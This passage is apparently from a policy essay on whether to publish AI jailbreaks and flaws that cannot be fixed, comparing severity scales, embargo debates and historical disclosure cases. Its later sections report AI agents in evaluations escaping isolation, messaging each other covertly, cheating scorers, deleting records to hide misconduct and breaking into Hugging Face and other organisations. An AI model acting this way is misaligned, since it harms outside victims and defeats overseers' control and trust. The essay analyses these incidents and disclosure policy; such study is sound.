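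| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Anyone can find it |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, raters stop scoring and give it level 0 (informational). Otherwise, they add up the scores to reach a provisional level from 0 to 4 (critical), which they may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

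Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how the same model behavior becomes less serious as attackers' other tools improve. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is serious. In a third, a present-day model finds it, but every scanner now detects it too, so the capability gain and the rating are both zero.

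On this scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public. Publishing a technique can therefore make it more serious, which is a reason for confidentiality whenever there is a real capability gain. If the gain is zero, the level is zero whether the technique is secret or public. Anyone deciding whether to publish should assess capability gain first.

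The reason for keeping a technique secret can also expire. A technique may deserve a high rating in June and none by December if a new open-weight model offers the same capability without a jailbreak. Anyone who withholds a technique because of its rating needs to reassess it as such models appear.

It is less clear what to do when there is no fix. The draft lets raters raise a jailbreak's severity level if it exploits a fundamental capability and has no near-term mitigation, which makes sense because the danger will last longer. But greater severity is a reason both to hide the method and to warn the people at risk, and the scale doesn't determine which to do. The scale was designed to help developers and governments describe a jailbreak in the same terms.

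Two of the rules could conflict over Amazon's technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique added no capability, which makes it informational. But if Moussouris is right, nobody could fix the behaviour properly, which might justify a higher rating. Anthropic's instruction to stop scoring when the capability gain is zero suggests that the informational rating should apply. That seems sensible, because a lack of mitigation matters little when attackers gain nothing from the technique.

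The scale can also miss an attention hazard. It measures capability gain against tools attackers can already access, so an effective public method that criminals have overlooked could score zero. Raters stop scoring at that zero, so the discoverability rating can't correct it. The score also depends on which tools the rater chooses for comparison, and a developer rating a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in finding good alternatives, because they lower the score.

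In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework. Each of its four scores runs from 0 to 3, and its baseline also moves. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the final rating, and that the Forum doesn't consider a jailbreak harmless just because it scores zero. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

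Under its measure of discovery, a technique scores zero if an attacker would need to spend heavily on computing, have privileged access or use specialised infrastructure to find it. This comes closer to measuring the rediscovery rate than Anthropic's draft does, because under that draft a confidential technique could score zero even if attackers would find it within a week.

### Embargoes when rediscovery is quick

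Open-source maintainers have been arguing about whether embargoes are still worth keeping, because AI tools may be speeding up the rediscovery of flaws. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, raised the question on the public mailing list oss-security. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop embargoing such reports.

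He gave practical reasons the next day. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but managing so many reports in private was leading to accidental leaks. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were still under embargo, and he worried that the companies running them might train later models on that material. Making reports public immediately would let more people help.

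Stanley also summarised the replies in favour of embargoes. Some AI companies promise business customers that a model won't learn from their prompts or pass information to other customers. New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than a 90-day embargo. Searching with these models is also slow and expensive, so the claim that somebody else could find the flaw may mean only that anyone can find anything with enough time and money. Stanley doubted that all the companies would keep their promises or that the delay would remain that long. He decided to keep advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

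In May, a contributor posting as ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers, while private ones let maintainers work at their own pace. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) replied that confidentiality creates its own burdens, which can delay the patch. If a criminal finds the same flaw with the same tool, attacks can begin while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. He suggested that duplicate reports could be a signal to drop an embargo. Another participant, Alan Coopersmith, pointed out that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of widely used internet address software seemed to agree with Stanley.

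Bachmeyer suspected that ROI AI's messages were machine-written marketing, but the objection about attackers is reasonable whoever made it. The first person to find a flaw may be honest, and not every flaw found with an AI tool is easy to find again. Bachmeyer's suggestion is useful because it relies on evidence about the particular flaw. Two independent reports in a week are better evidence of a flaw's rediscovery rate than the use of a language model to find it.

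The maintainers' case for publicity depends partly on getting help with a patch, so it applies only in part to AI flaws that nobody can fix, because publishing a jailbreak won't bring in volunteers to retrain a company's model. The point about rediscovery still applies, and FAR.AI's tests give a rough estimate of what rediscovery costs. Its search cost about $58 for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the two models where it found none, the search had cost more than $14,200.

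These prices make a much stronger case for withholding a jailbreak of Fable 5 than for withholding one of Grok 4.5. They don't include the skill needed to build the tools, so secrecy may still slow less capable attackers. Even so, they are a better guide than a general belief that AI has made embargoes pointless.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer can restrict access to a dangerous capability in a closed model only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it too. Keeping the capability secret is unlikely to be useful for much longer than that.

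Estimates for cybersecurity are now in months. NIST estimates about four months for GLM-5.3, which is consistent with Anthropic's tests of the model. In June, Moussouris predicted that many open-weight and foreign systems would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months".

The delay varies by task. There was none for the flaws in Amazon's report, if Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7. But by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks two months after Mythos 5 was released. These estimates also start from public announcements, and developers have usually had a new capability for some time by then. The delay could grow in future if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights.

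Keeping a flaw secret helps much less if attackers can soon get the same capability elsewhere. In the exposure model's slow-rediscovery case, secrecy about an unfixable flaw prevents about 15 months of exposure over two years. That falls to about 3.7 months if an open model gives every attacker the same capability after four months. The benefit could be smaller still if a rival's hosted model offered the same help with weaker safeguards.

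Secrecy about a technique can last longer than this estimate if people with the open model still need the technique. For example, knowledge of how to plan an attack on a power grid could remain rare after the software needed for part of the attack had become common. The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding how long to withhold information about what a model can do than about a particular method.

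### Using the interval to prepare

The first developer to reach a new AI capability usually needs a great deal of money and computing power, but the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that society should use the time before the capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner thinks it is more realistic to treat the first appearance of a dangerous capability as a warning that it will soon be common.

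*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument for adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a capability causes once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, if criminals can imitate any customer's voice, a bank could stop accepting voices as proof of identity, add a second check to large transfers and compensate the people who still lose money. None of these steps requires fixing the model that produces the voices. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development, so their argument doesn't require developers to release everything.

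Defenders can adapt only if they know what is coming. A bank can't prepare for convincing voice imitation if the developer that first achieved it says nothing. If secrecy will last only a few months, its main benefit is giving defenders time to prepare, and that benefit is lost if the capability is hidden from them too. The bank needs to know how good the imitations are, how much they cost and when criminals are likely to have them, but not how to produce them or get past a model's safeguards.

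Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles this approach. When the company announced it on 7 April 2026, it told the public what Mythos Preview could do and gave selected defenders access to the model. By May, participants had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the model rated more than a quarter of them high-severity or critical. Defenders had four or five months before GLM-5.3 appeared, which may be long enough to warn people but too short for overworked maintainers to act.

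Limited access has critics too. Justin Beals, chief executive of the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy" and that the organisations with access would become valuable targets. He wanted evidence that outsiders could verify. Signatories of the open letter about Fable 5 argued that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving, which used up some of the time available without helping anyone prepare.

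Whether a warning has to be public depends on how many people must act on it. If a new capability mainly affects a few companies that make a particular chemical, a developer or government could brief them privately. Cyberattacks threaten nearly every organisation that uses a computer, so private briefings can't reach everyone at risk. A public announcement carries an attention hazard, because it can alert attackers to the capability, and it may also encourage rival developers by showing that the capability is achievable. These risks are reasons to leave out the method, but defenders still need the announcement to learn about the threat in time.

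The adaptation argument is weaker where people can do little to prepare. Banks can change their identity checks in a few months, but developing and distributing a vaccine against an unknown virus takes longer. For capabilities that are this hard to prepare for, even a short period of secrecy may be more useful than a general public warning, provided that the people working on defences are told privately.

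## What happened when other unfixable flaws were published

The only complete remedy for a flaw built into a lock or chip is usually a replacement, which owners may take years to buy. Dangerous scientific knowledge is even harder to deal with, because nobody can replace it. Researchers have published such flaws and findings anyway, sometimes against strong opposition. The results give some evidence of what publication does when it can't lead to a quick patch.

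### Master-keyed locks

Many offices, schools and blocks of flats have master-keyed locks, which each open with their own key and with a master key that fits every lock in the system. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, worked out that anyone with one ordinary key could make the master key cheaply, with little skill and without leaving evidence. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) warned owners that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys.

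Blaze first told locksmiths, police and security specialists privately. He went public after seeing some evidence that the method was circulating among criminals and judging that a warning would do more good than harm. He released the full research paper, including the method, and a fact sheet of precautions. For example, an organisation could give each department its own master key to limit what one dishonest employee could open. FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* passed the warning on to building managers.

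Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, describes the angry letters locksmiths sent him after he published the method. Most complained both that everyone already knew it and that publishing it was too dangerous. Both complaints could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths, though Blaze thought they cancelled each other out. A method known to locksmiths, some burglars and some students can still be new to most keyholders with a grudge.

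Silence about the weakness had also harmed customers. Blaze had heard that the industry had known about it for more than fifty years without warning them. Manufacturers had designed locks that resisted the attack, but few customers bought them, since they didn't know about the risk.

The locksmiths' main argument, as Blaze recalled many years later in *I was recently reminded of this*, was that fixing the locks would be so expensive that everyone was better off keeping quiet. Blaze rejects this argument and has no regrets, but he concedes that silence "kind of worked" for about a hundred years. Nobody knows how many burglars used the method before 2003 or how many more used it afterwards, and nobody seems to have counted the buildings that changed their locks.

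### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card, introduced in 1994, that people use to pay for public transport and to enter buildings, including banks and military bases. Its security depended on a secret encryption method. In December 2007 two German researchers publicly described part of it. On 7 March 2008 a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, used a cloned card to open a secure door on its own campus.

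The university told the Dutch government the same day. That weekend the government tightened access to sensitive buildings and alerted friendly agencies abroad, but the cards were no safer. NXP, the company that made them, learned of the flaw on Sunday, and the public learned of it on Wednesday, when the university demonstrated the attack. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says its researchers then withheld further details to give NXP and others time to act.

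The team planned to publish the method at a conference in October. NXP wanted them to wait until 2010 and, according to Computable, did not accept the university's offer to let an arbitrator decide the date. In July the company asked a court to block the paper's publication. Out-Law quotes NXP's argument that using the encryption method in an attack took considerable expertise, but that ready-made tools would remove the need for it. NXP also said that some customers would need years to change their systems.

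The court refused on 18 July, and the paper appeared in October. The team also released a paper on countermeasures for organisations that had to keep using the cards. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* lists this second paper among its results.

Fraud on Dutch public transport seems to have been limited. In early 2008 the research institute TNO predicted that criminals would not find it profitable to forge tickets, and advised replacing the cards within two years. Radboud researchers criticised its report at the time, but two of them later accepted that TNO had been right on both points. This is weak evidence about break-ins at buildings, which owners might not notice or report.

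Replacement was slow and incomplete. NXP had announced a more secure successor in 2008, but many operators, especially in Asia, chose hardened versions of the old card to avoid the cost of changing their whole system. Teuwen wrote in *MIFARE Classic* in 2024 that the cards were still widely used. He had found new attacks on a version that a Chinese manufacturer released in 2020 to resist the known ones.

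*The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* (2015), by Verdult of the Radboud team, cites Dutch government guidance that treats 60 days as a reasonable delay before publishing a software flaw and six months for a hardware flaw. Six months is far too short to replace the cards in a national transport system, but long enough to warn the organisations that use them and to put a guard on an important door.

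### The Megamos car immobiliser

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used a chip called Megamos Crypto. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, Verdult and another Radboud researcher found weaknesses in it and planned to present them in August 2013.

Volkswagen feared that criminal gangs would use the paper to steal cars, so it asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing it unedited. The researchers refused to cut it, and on 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction (The IPKat, *Can you Tango with a Megamos?*, 2013). The University of Birmingham then deferred publication in any form.

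Some news coverage made the paper sound worse than it was. cyberinfocts' *Volkswagen wins high court block on luxury car hack codes* (2013), a repost of one such report, claimed that the paper contained the start codes for several brands of car. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that the paper disclosed the algorithm behind the immobiliser. A thief would still have had to attack each car's key or immobiliser.

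The researchers and Volkswagen eventually reached an agreement, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The injunction had delayed publication by two years. In that time, manufacturers could choose a better chip for new models, but cars already on the road kept the old one unless somebody replaced it. Since many cars last well over ten years, most owners of affected cars were probably still driving them in 2015. Nobody appears to have published a count of thefts that used this method, before or after the paper came out.

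### Why the two courts disagreed

Both courts made preliminary decisions that weighed freedom of expression against the possible harm from publication. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* reports that the Dutch court relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which required NXP to show convincingly that a pressing social need justified a ban. The court found that Radboud had acted with due care and that telling people about the chip's flaws would help them take measures against the risks.

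According to Silicon Semiconductor, the Dutch court also held that any damage to NXP came from producing and selling a flawed chip, not from the article. This assigns responsibility fairly, but it doesn't show that publication was safe. A burglar who clones a card may need both the flawed chip and the published method. Verdult similarly argues that researchers identify weaknesses and don't create them. He adds that unpublished vulnerabilities are no less dangerous than published ones, but this is true only if attackers already know about them.

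The English case depended largely on how the researchers had obtained the algorithm. They had extracted it from software sold with a device for programming car keys, which had been on the market since 2009. Birss thought the software's origin looked suspect and that the researchers had paid too little attention to it. Volkswagen could therefore argue that they were about to publish its confidential information. NXP's confidentiality claim was weaker because the Radboud team had worked out the MIFARE method by studying cards and readers.

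Birss recognised the value of academic speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. A partial ban was also easier to justify. Volkswagen objected to particular details and the researchers could have published the rest, whereas the Dutch court had to decide whether a whole article should appear in October.

The courts also drew different conclusions from what was already available. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reports the Radboud researchers' argument that clones of the MIFARE chip had existed since 2004. Mondaq's *Oystercard maker fails in legal attempt to prevent students publishing details* suggests that earlier research by others helped the researchers' case. The Megamos algorithm was also inside a product that any thief could buy, but Birss did not think this made it public, because somebody still had to extract it.

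The two rulings are better evidence of how courts divide responsibility than of which publication was more dangerous, because how a researcher obtained a method matters a great deal in law but doesn't affect what an attacker can do with it.

### The checkm8 flaw in Apple devices

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, code that exploits a flaw to take control of an iPhone or iPad as it starts. The flaw is in the first code the device runs, which is stored in memory that Apple can't alter after manufacture. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. "Jailbreak" here has its older meaning of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device.

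Nobody is known to have asked axi0mX to keep the flaw secret. Apple had changed related code in 2018, and axi0mX said they found the flaw by studying that change. Others could have done the same, so the flaw might not have stayed secret for long.

The flaw was less dangerous than its permanence suggested. An attacker needed to hold the device. Schneier's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* explains that the attacker also had to repeat the attack every time the device restarted. On most of the affected phones, a strong passcode still protected much of the owner's data. Hobbyists soon built tools that let people modify their own phones, security researchers gained a way to examine Apple's software, and forensic companies used the flaw to extract data from phones that police had seized.

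SlashGear's *iOS checkm8 Exploit Promises Unpatchable Jailbreaks With Some Caveats* reported that Apple's newest phones did not have the flaw. Worried owners could upgrade, although Apple kept selling the iPod touch, which had the flaw, until May 2022. Most people probably replaced their phones for other reasons.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it spreads poorly between humans. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The teams submitted papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

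In December 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work, because it feared that somebody might use those details to start a pandemic. The following month, leading flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of experiment. The pause lasted about a year.

Scientists and health officials in many countries had a legitimate use for the missing details, and governments could not quickly set up a way to share them only with those people. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier corrected a widespread impression that his altered virus had killed ferrets that caught it through the air. As in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, many people arguing had not seen the paper.

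At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority thought the revised papers did not seem to give readers an immediate means of causing harm. They had also heard new evidence that the findings could help officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

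There was nothing to replace in this case. Governments could monitor wild viruses and stockpile vaccines, but the knowledge has remained available. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause an outbreak.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Could owners replace the flawed object? | Precautions before replacement | What attackers may already have had | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
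| Master-keyed locks | Yes, at considerable cost | Separate master keys, alarms | The method, in some circles | Burglary and attacks on residents |
| MIFARE Classic | Yes, over years | Guards and extra checks | Cloned chips and part of the method | Break-ins at sensitive sites |
| Megamos | Only with new hardware | A mechanical steering lock | The algorithm, inside a product on sale | Theft of many cars |
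| checkm8 | Yes, with a newer device | Keeping hold of the phone, a strong passcode | Clues in Apple's 2018 change | Access to data on stolen or seized phones |
| H5N1 | No | Monitoring and vaccines | Earlier research on influenza | A pandemic |

The case for publication was strongest where owners could act on a warning. Blaze's readers could change how they used their locks, and the Dutch government protected important buildings within days. The case was weaker for cars, since an extra steering lock is a nuisance and many drivers would never hear about the problem. For H5N1, ordinary people could do almost nothing, so the benefits depended on fairly few scientists and officials.

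None of these cases shows how much harm publication caused or prevented, because nobody could observe what would have happened without it. Even the harm that did occur is poorly recorded, since a copied key or card may leave no trace. The sample is also biased, because these cases are well known only because somebody published or went to court. A flaw that stayed secret for decades would not appear here, whether secrecy had protected people or let a few criminals keep using it.

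The absence of a disaster is especially weak evidence that publishing the H5N1 work was safe. If publication had added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deliberate pandemic each year, which would be a very serious risk, the probability of seeing no such pandemic in the 14 years since would still be about 98.6%. The lack of a pandemic therefore can't show that the board was right to reverse its advice, and it couldn't have shown that the original advice was right if the work had stayed secret.

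### How closely AI models resemble these cases

The case for delaying publication until owners have replaced a flawed product depends on how fast they replace it. If products last L years on average and owners replace them at a constant rate, the share replaced after t years is 1 − e^(−t/L). Suppose a smart card lasts five years on average. Owners would replace 11% of cards in seven months, roughly the delay the Radboud team gave NXP, and 33% in the two years or so that NXP wanted. The five-year lifetime is an assumption, but the result suggests that even the longer delay would have left most of the old cards in use.

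Developers often retire hosted models much sooner than this. If hosted models lasted one year on average, 44% would be retired within seven months and 86% within two years. A finder could therefore keep a jailbreak of a hosted model confidential until the developer retires that model. Downloaded weights remain usable indefinitely, so waiting has no similar benefit for them.

Retiring a model helps only if its successor doesn't have the same flaw. Apple's newer phones didn't have the checkm8 flaw, but AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A new model may therefore share its predecessor's flaw, as new master-keyed locks did. Before publishing a technique that worked on a retired model, a researcher would need to test it on the models people use now.

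Secrecy can also increase the number of flawed products in use. Customers kept buying vulnerable locks because nobody had warned them, and the Netherlands was about to introduce the MIFARE Classic nationwide when researchers broke it. Similarly, a company may choose a flawed model for its customer-service assistant if nobody has disclosed the flaw.

Publishing AI flaws may be more dangerous than the physical cases suggest. Someone who wanted to use a master key, a cloned card, a Megamos attack or checkm8 had to go to a particular door, car or phone, and risked being caught there. But anyone with an internet connection can paste a published jailbreak prompt into a hosted model, and one person can use software to repeat the attack thousands of times, which can make the flaw much more harmful.

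The H5N1 papers are a closer comparison than flaws in locks or cards for jailbreaks that help people make weapons, because the worst harm could be very large and the potential victims can do little to protect themselves. Readers of the H5N1 papers still needed a laboratory and years of training to use them. A jailbroken model might provide some of that expertise, but not the laboratory.

Part of the case for publishing the H5N1 details was that they were difficult to share privately. This is a much weaker reason to publish a jailbreak of a hosted model in full, because far fewer people have a legitimate use for the details.

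## What publication achieves when there is no fix

The security researcher Michael Bargury sees the lack of a fix as a reason to publish, though others use it to argue for confidentiality. If no fix is coming, people can rely only on their own precautions, and they can't take any against a danger nobody has told them about. He makes this argument about prompt injection in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, on his blog mbgsec.

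### Bargury's argument

AI companies ask researchers to report successful prompt injections privately, as they would software bugs. Bargury objects that blocking the reported prompt does little to protect users, because another will work, often the same day. Calling the problem "fixed" gives defenders false confidence. An attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent can do for its owner, and the vendor set those limits when it designed the product. Bargury therefore sees a successful injection as a demonstration of the vendor's trade-off between power and risk. He still favours private reports where a vendor has made a mistake it can correct.

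The exposure model helps to show when he is right, once it includes the precautions people can take themselves. If attackers would take two years on average to find a method, readers' precautions would have to remove about 63% of the exposure under publication for publishing to do more good than harm. If attackers would find an equivalent within a day, roughly as Bargury describes, even slight precautions are enough. A warning that leaves out the method doesn't have to pass this test, because it helps attackers very little.

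Bargury wants researchers to treat prompt injections like malware. Researchers don't report each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. They publish its hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise the file without helping anyone rebuild it. This works less well for prompts, because rewording a prompt changes its hash. A description broad enough to catch the variants might also reveal the technique.

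He partly avoids this problem by recommending that disclosures describe an agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt. He also thinks organisations need "visceral examples" of what could go wrong, but a recording of an agent leaking a file can be vivid without showing the text that caused the leak.

The argument for publication is weaker when the people at risk didn't choose the product. A hospital patient can't avoid the AI assistant that reads the hospital's email, so a warning helps her only if the hospital acts on it. If the hospital doesn't act, publishing a working prompt injection increases her risk without helping her.

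A warning can help some of the people an agent attacks, even if they have never dealt with its developer. Unlike the potential victims of a biological weapon, they have records they can check. After researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had misused other wikis, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites. Willison recounts that the foundation found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

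### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it includes for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The company summarises its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

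OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents misused an internal service that supplied them with software, both to leave messages for each other and to get online. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, discovered new flaws in the platform, and took over parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's systems, but the company didn't know whose it was. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to Hugging Face credentials in its AI agents' files, and the two companies compared their evidence the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The public notice made it easier to connect the two companies'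 evidence, though OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face anyway once it found the credentials.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an independent account by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

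### Correctable faults and the models' tendencies

Many of the faults were in OpenAI's own network and procedures, which it could change. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company cut the agents' access to the software service, stopped giving them a shared credential and blocked the test from running. It now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. JFrog, which makes the software service, worked with OpenAI to fix the service's flaws.

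OpenAI also had warnings it could have acted on, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the test but decided it didn't need to stop.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because the company has used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour.

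The models' tendency to act this way is much harder to remove. OpenAI identifies four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The test included 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Some training had also rewarded agents for cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again.

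Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they realised it was out of scope and unethical. A few refused to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those on the board were already looking for ways to cheat or had met others who were, so the 90% figure can't be taken as the share of all agents that would attack a company.

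OpenAI reports that the instructions and software surrounding its public models can make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is a large mitigation, but the flaw remains. If 20,000 agents took a test and one in 20 would otherwise attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten attackers, and in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

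People in the industry disagree about how much it will help to improve containment. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that some people at OpenAI see the attack as a one-off that improved controls make less likely to recur. Other executives and researchers doubt that anyone can anticipate every route a persistent model might try. Both views could be right, since OpenAI may have blocked the routes used in July without removing the tendency to look for new ones.

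Later incidents support that distinction. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data. The same month, Anthropic reported on a test in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real project. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company found it "very difficult" to steer the model away from the attack, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people.

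### What the August reports added

The public had known since July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report added that agents had also hacked the company's own systems, cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Wijk and colleagues added that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

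The two accounts emphasize different reasons for what the agents did. OpenAI's summary describes looking up solutions online as a main reason. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, because many already had the answers and feared that the scorer would reject them. OpenAI describes this fear too, but the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better might stop an agent from copying them but not from trying to deceive the scorer.

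Few readers needed the details of the attack to learn from it. JFrog needed an exact description of the flaws in its product, and OpenAI first reported one to the company privately on 6 July. Other companies using that product needed to know which version contained the fixes. Researchers studying the agents' behaviour needed excerpts from their reasoning and counts of certain actions, neither of which explains how to break into a server.

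Security teams could also learn the main lessons before August. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cites the July notices and concludes that the lasting lessons were old ones, such as isolating systems that run code, limiting what credentials allow and monitoring their use. The technical steps were more useful to engineers checking systems built like OpenAI's or Hugging Face's. Publishing those steps was ordinary software disclosure for the flaws that JFrog had fixed.

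The behaviour that nobody can fully fix is also the safest part of the incident to describe. No outsider tricked the agents into attacking Hugging Face, so an account of why they did it contains no prompt to copy. Publication still carries some attention hazard, because OpenAI expects criminals to build groups of attacking agents deliberately, and its report shows them that such groups can work.

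### How people used the published incidents

Other developers benefited most directly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's July notice, which disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test, prompted the company to review its own tests. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, two days after the notice, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Events that rare are easy to miss unless somebody has a reason to look for them, and OpenAI's disclosure was enough to provide one.

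The cause was different at Anthropic. Its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, though Claude had been told in the prompt that it had no access. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that an invented company name in one test matched a real web address. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked a company during an Irregular test. Irregular's other clients needed to know which contractor was involved and the general cause in order to check their own tests, but they didn't need to know how Claude had broken in.

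News of the incidents didn't prevent all similar ones. Between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's notice, agents tested by AISI took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. AISI identified 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a warning about a failure of isolation may not have seemed relevant. A warning about the agents' tendencies might have been more useful.

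Publication can also let victims learn that they were affected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and by 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. Private notice is enough when the developer knows who the victims are and can contact them. But one of Anthropic's models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. The owner of such a system could check it if a public notice named the package and gave the time.

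Outsiders found more victims by looking for similar traces. In early September, researchers reported that agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found more affected sites within hours. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). Cable, Chiu and colleagues then traced agent activity back to at least March and linked some of it to agents already attributed to OpenAI (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026).

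These searches depended on knowing which kinds of site the agents had used, when they were active and what their messages looked like. Such traces are more specific than the general cause but less specific than the technique. They help people recognise an incident without teaching them how to cause one, although they can reveal part of the method if it is unusual.

Organisations can restrict what their agents may access. On 27 July, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) offered guidance to security leaders whose organisations use agents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also used the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures to advise organisations deploying agents. It said that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. To compare an incident with its own arrangements, an organisation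 needs to know the incident's general cause and what access the agent had.

Individual users need even less detail. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Someone who learns this can stop uploading private pictures, or use another product, without knowing how the leak happened. It is hard to tell how many people do so, and users who need a product for work may have little choice.

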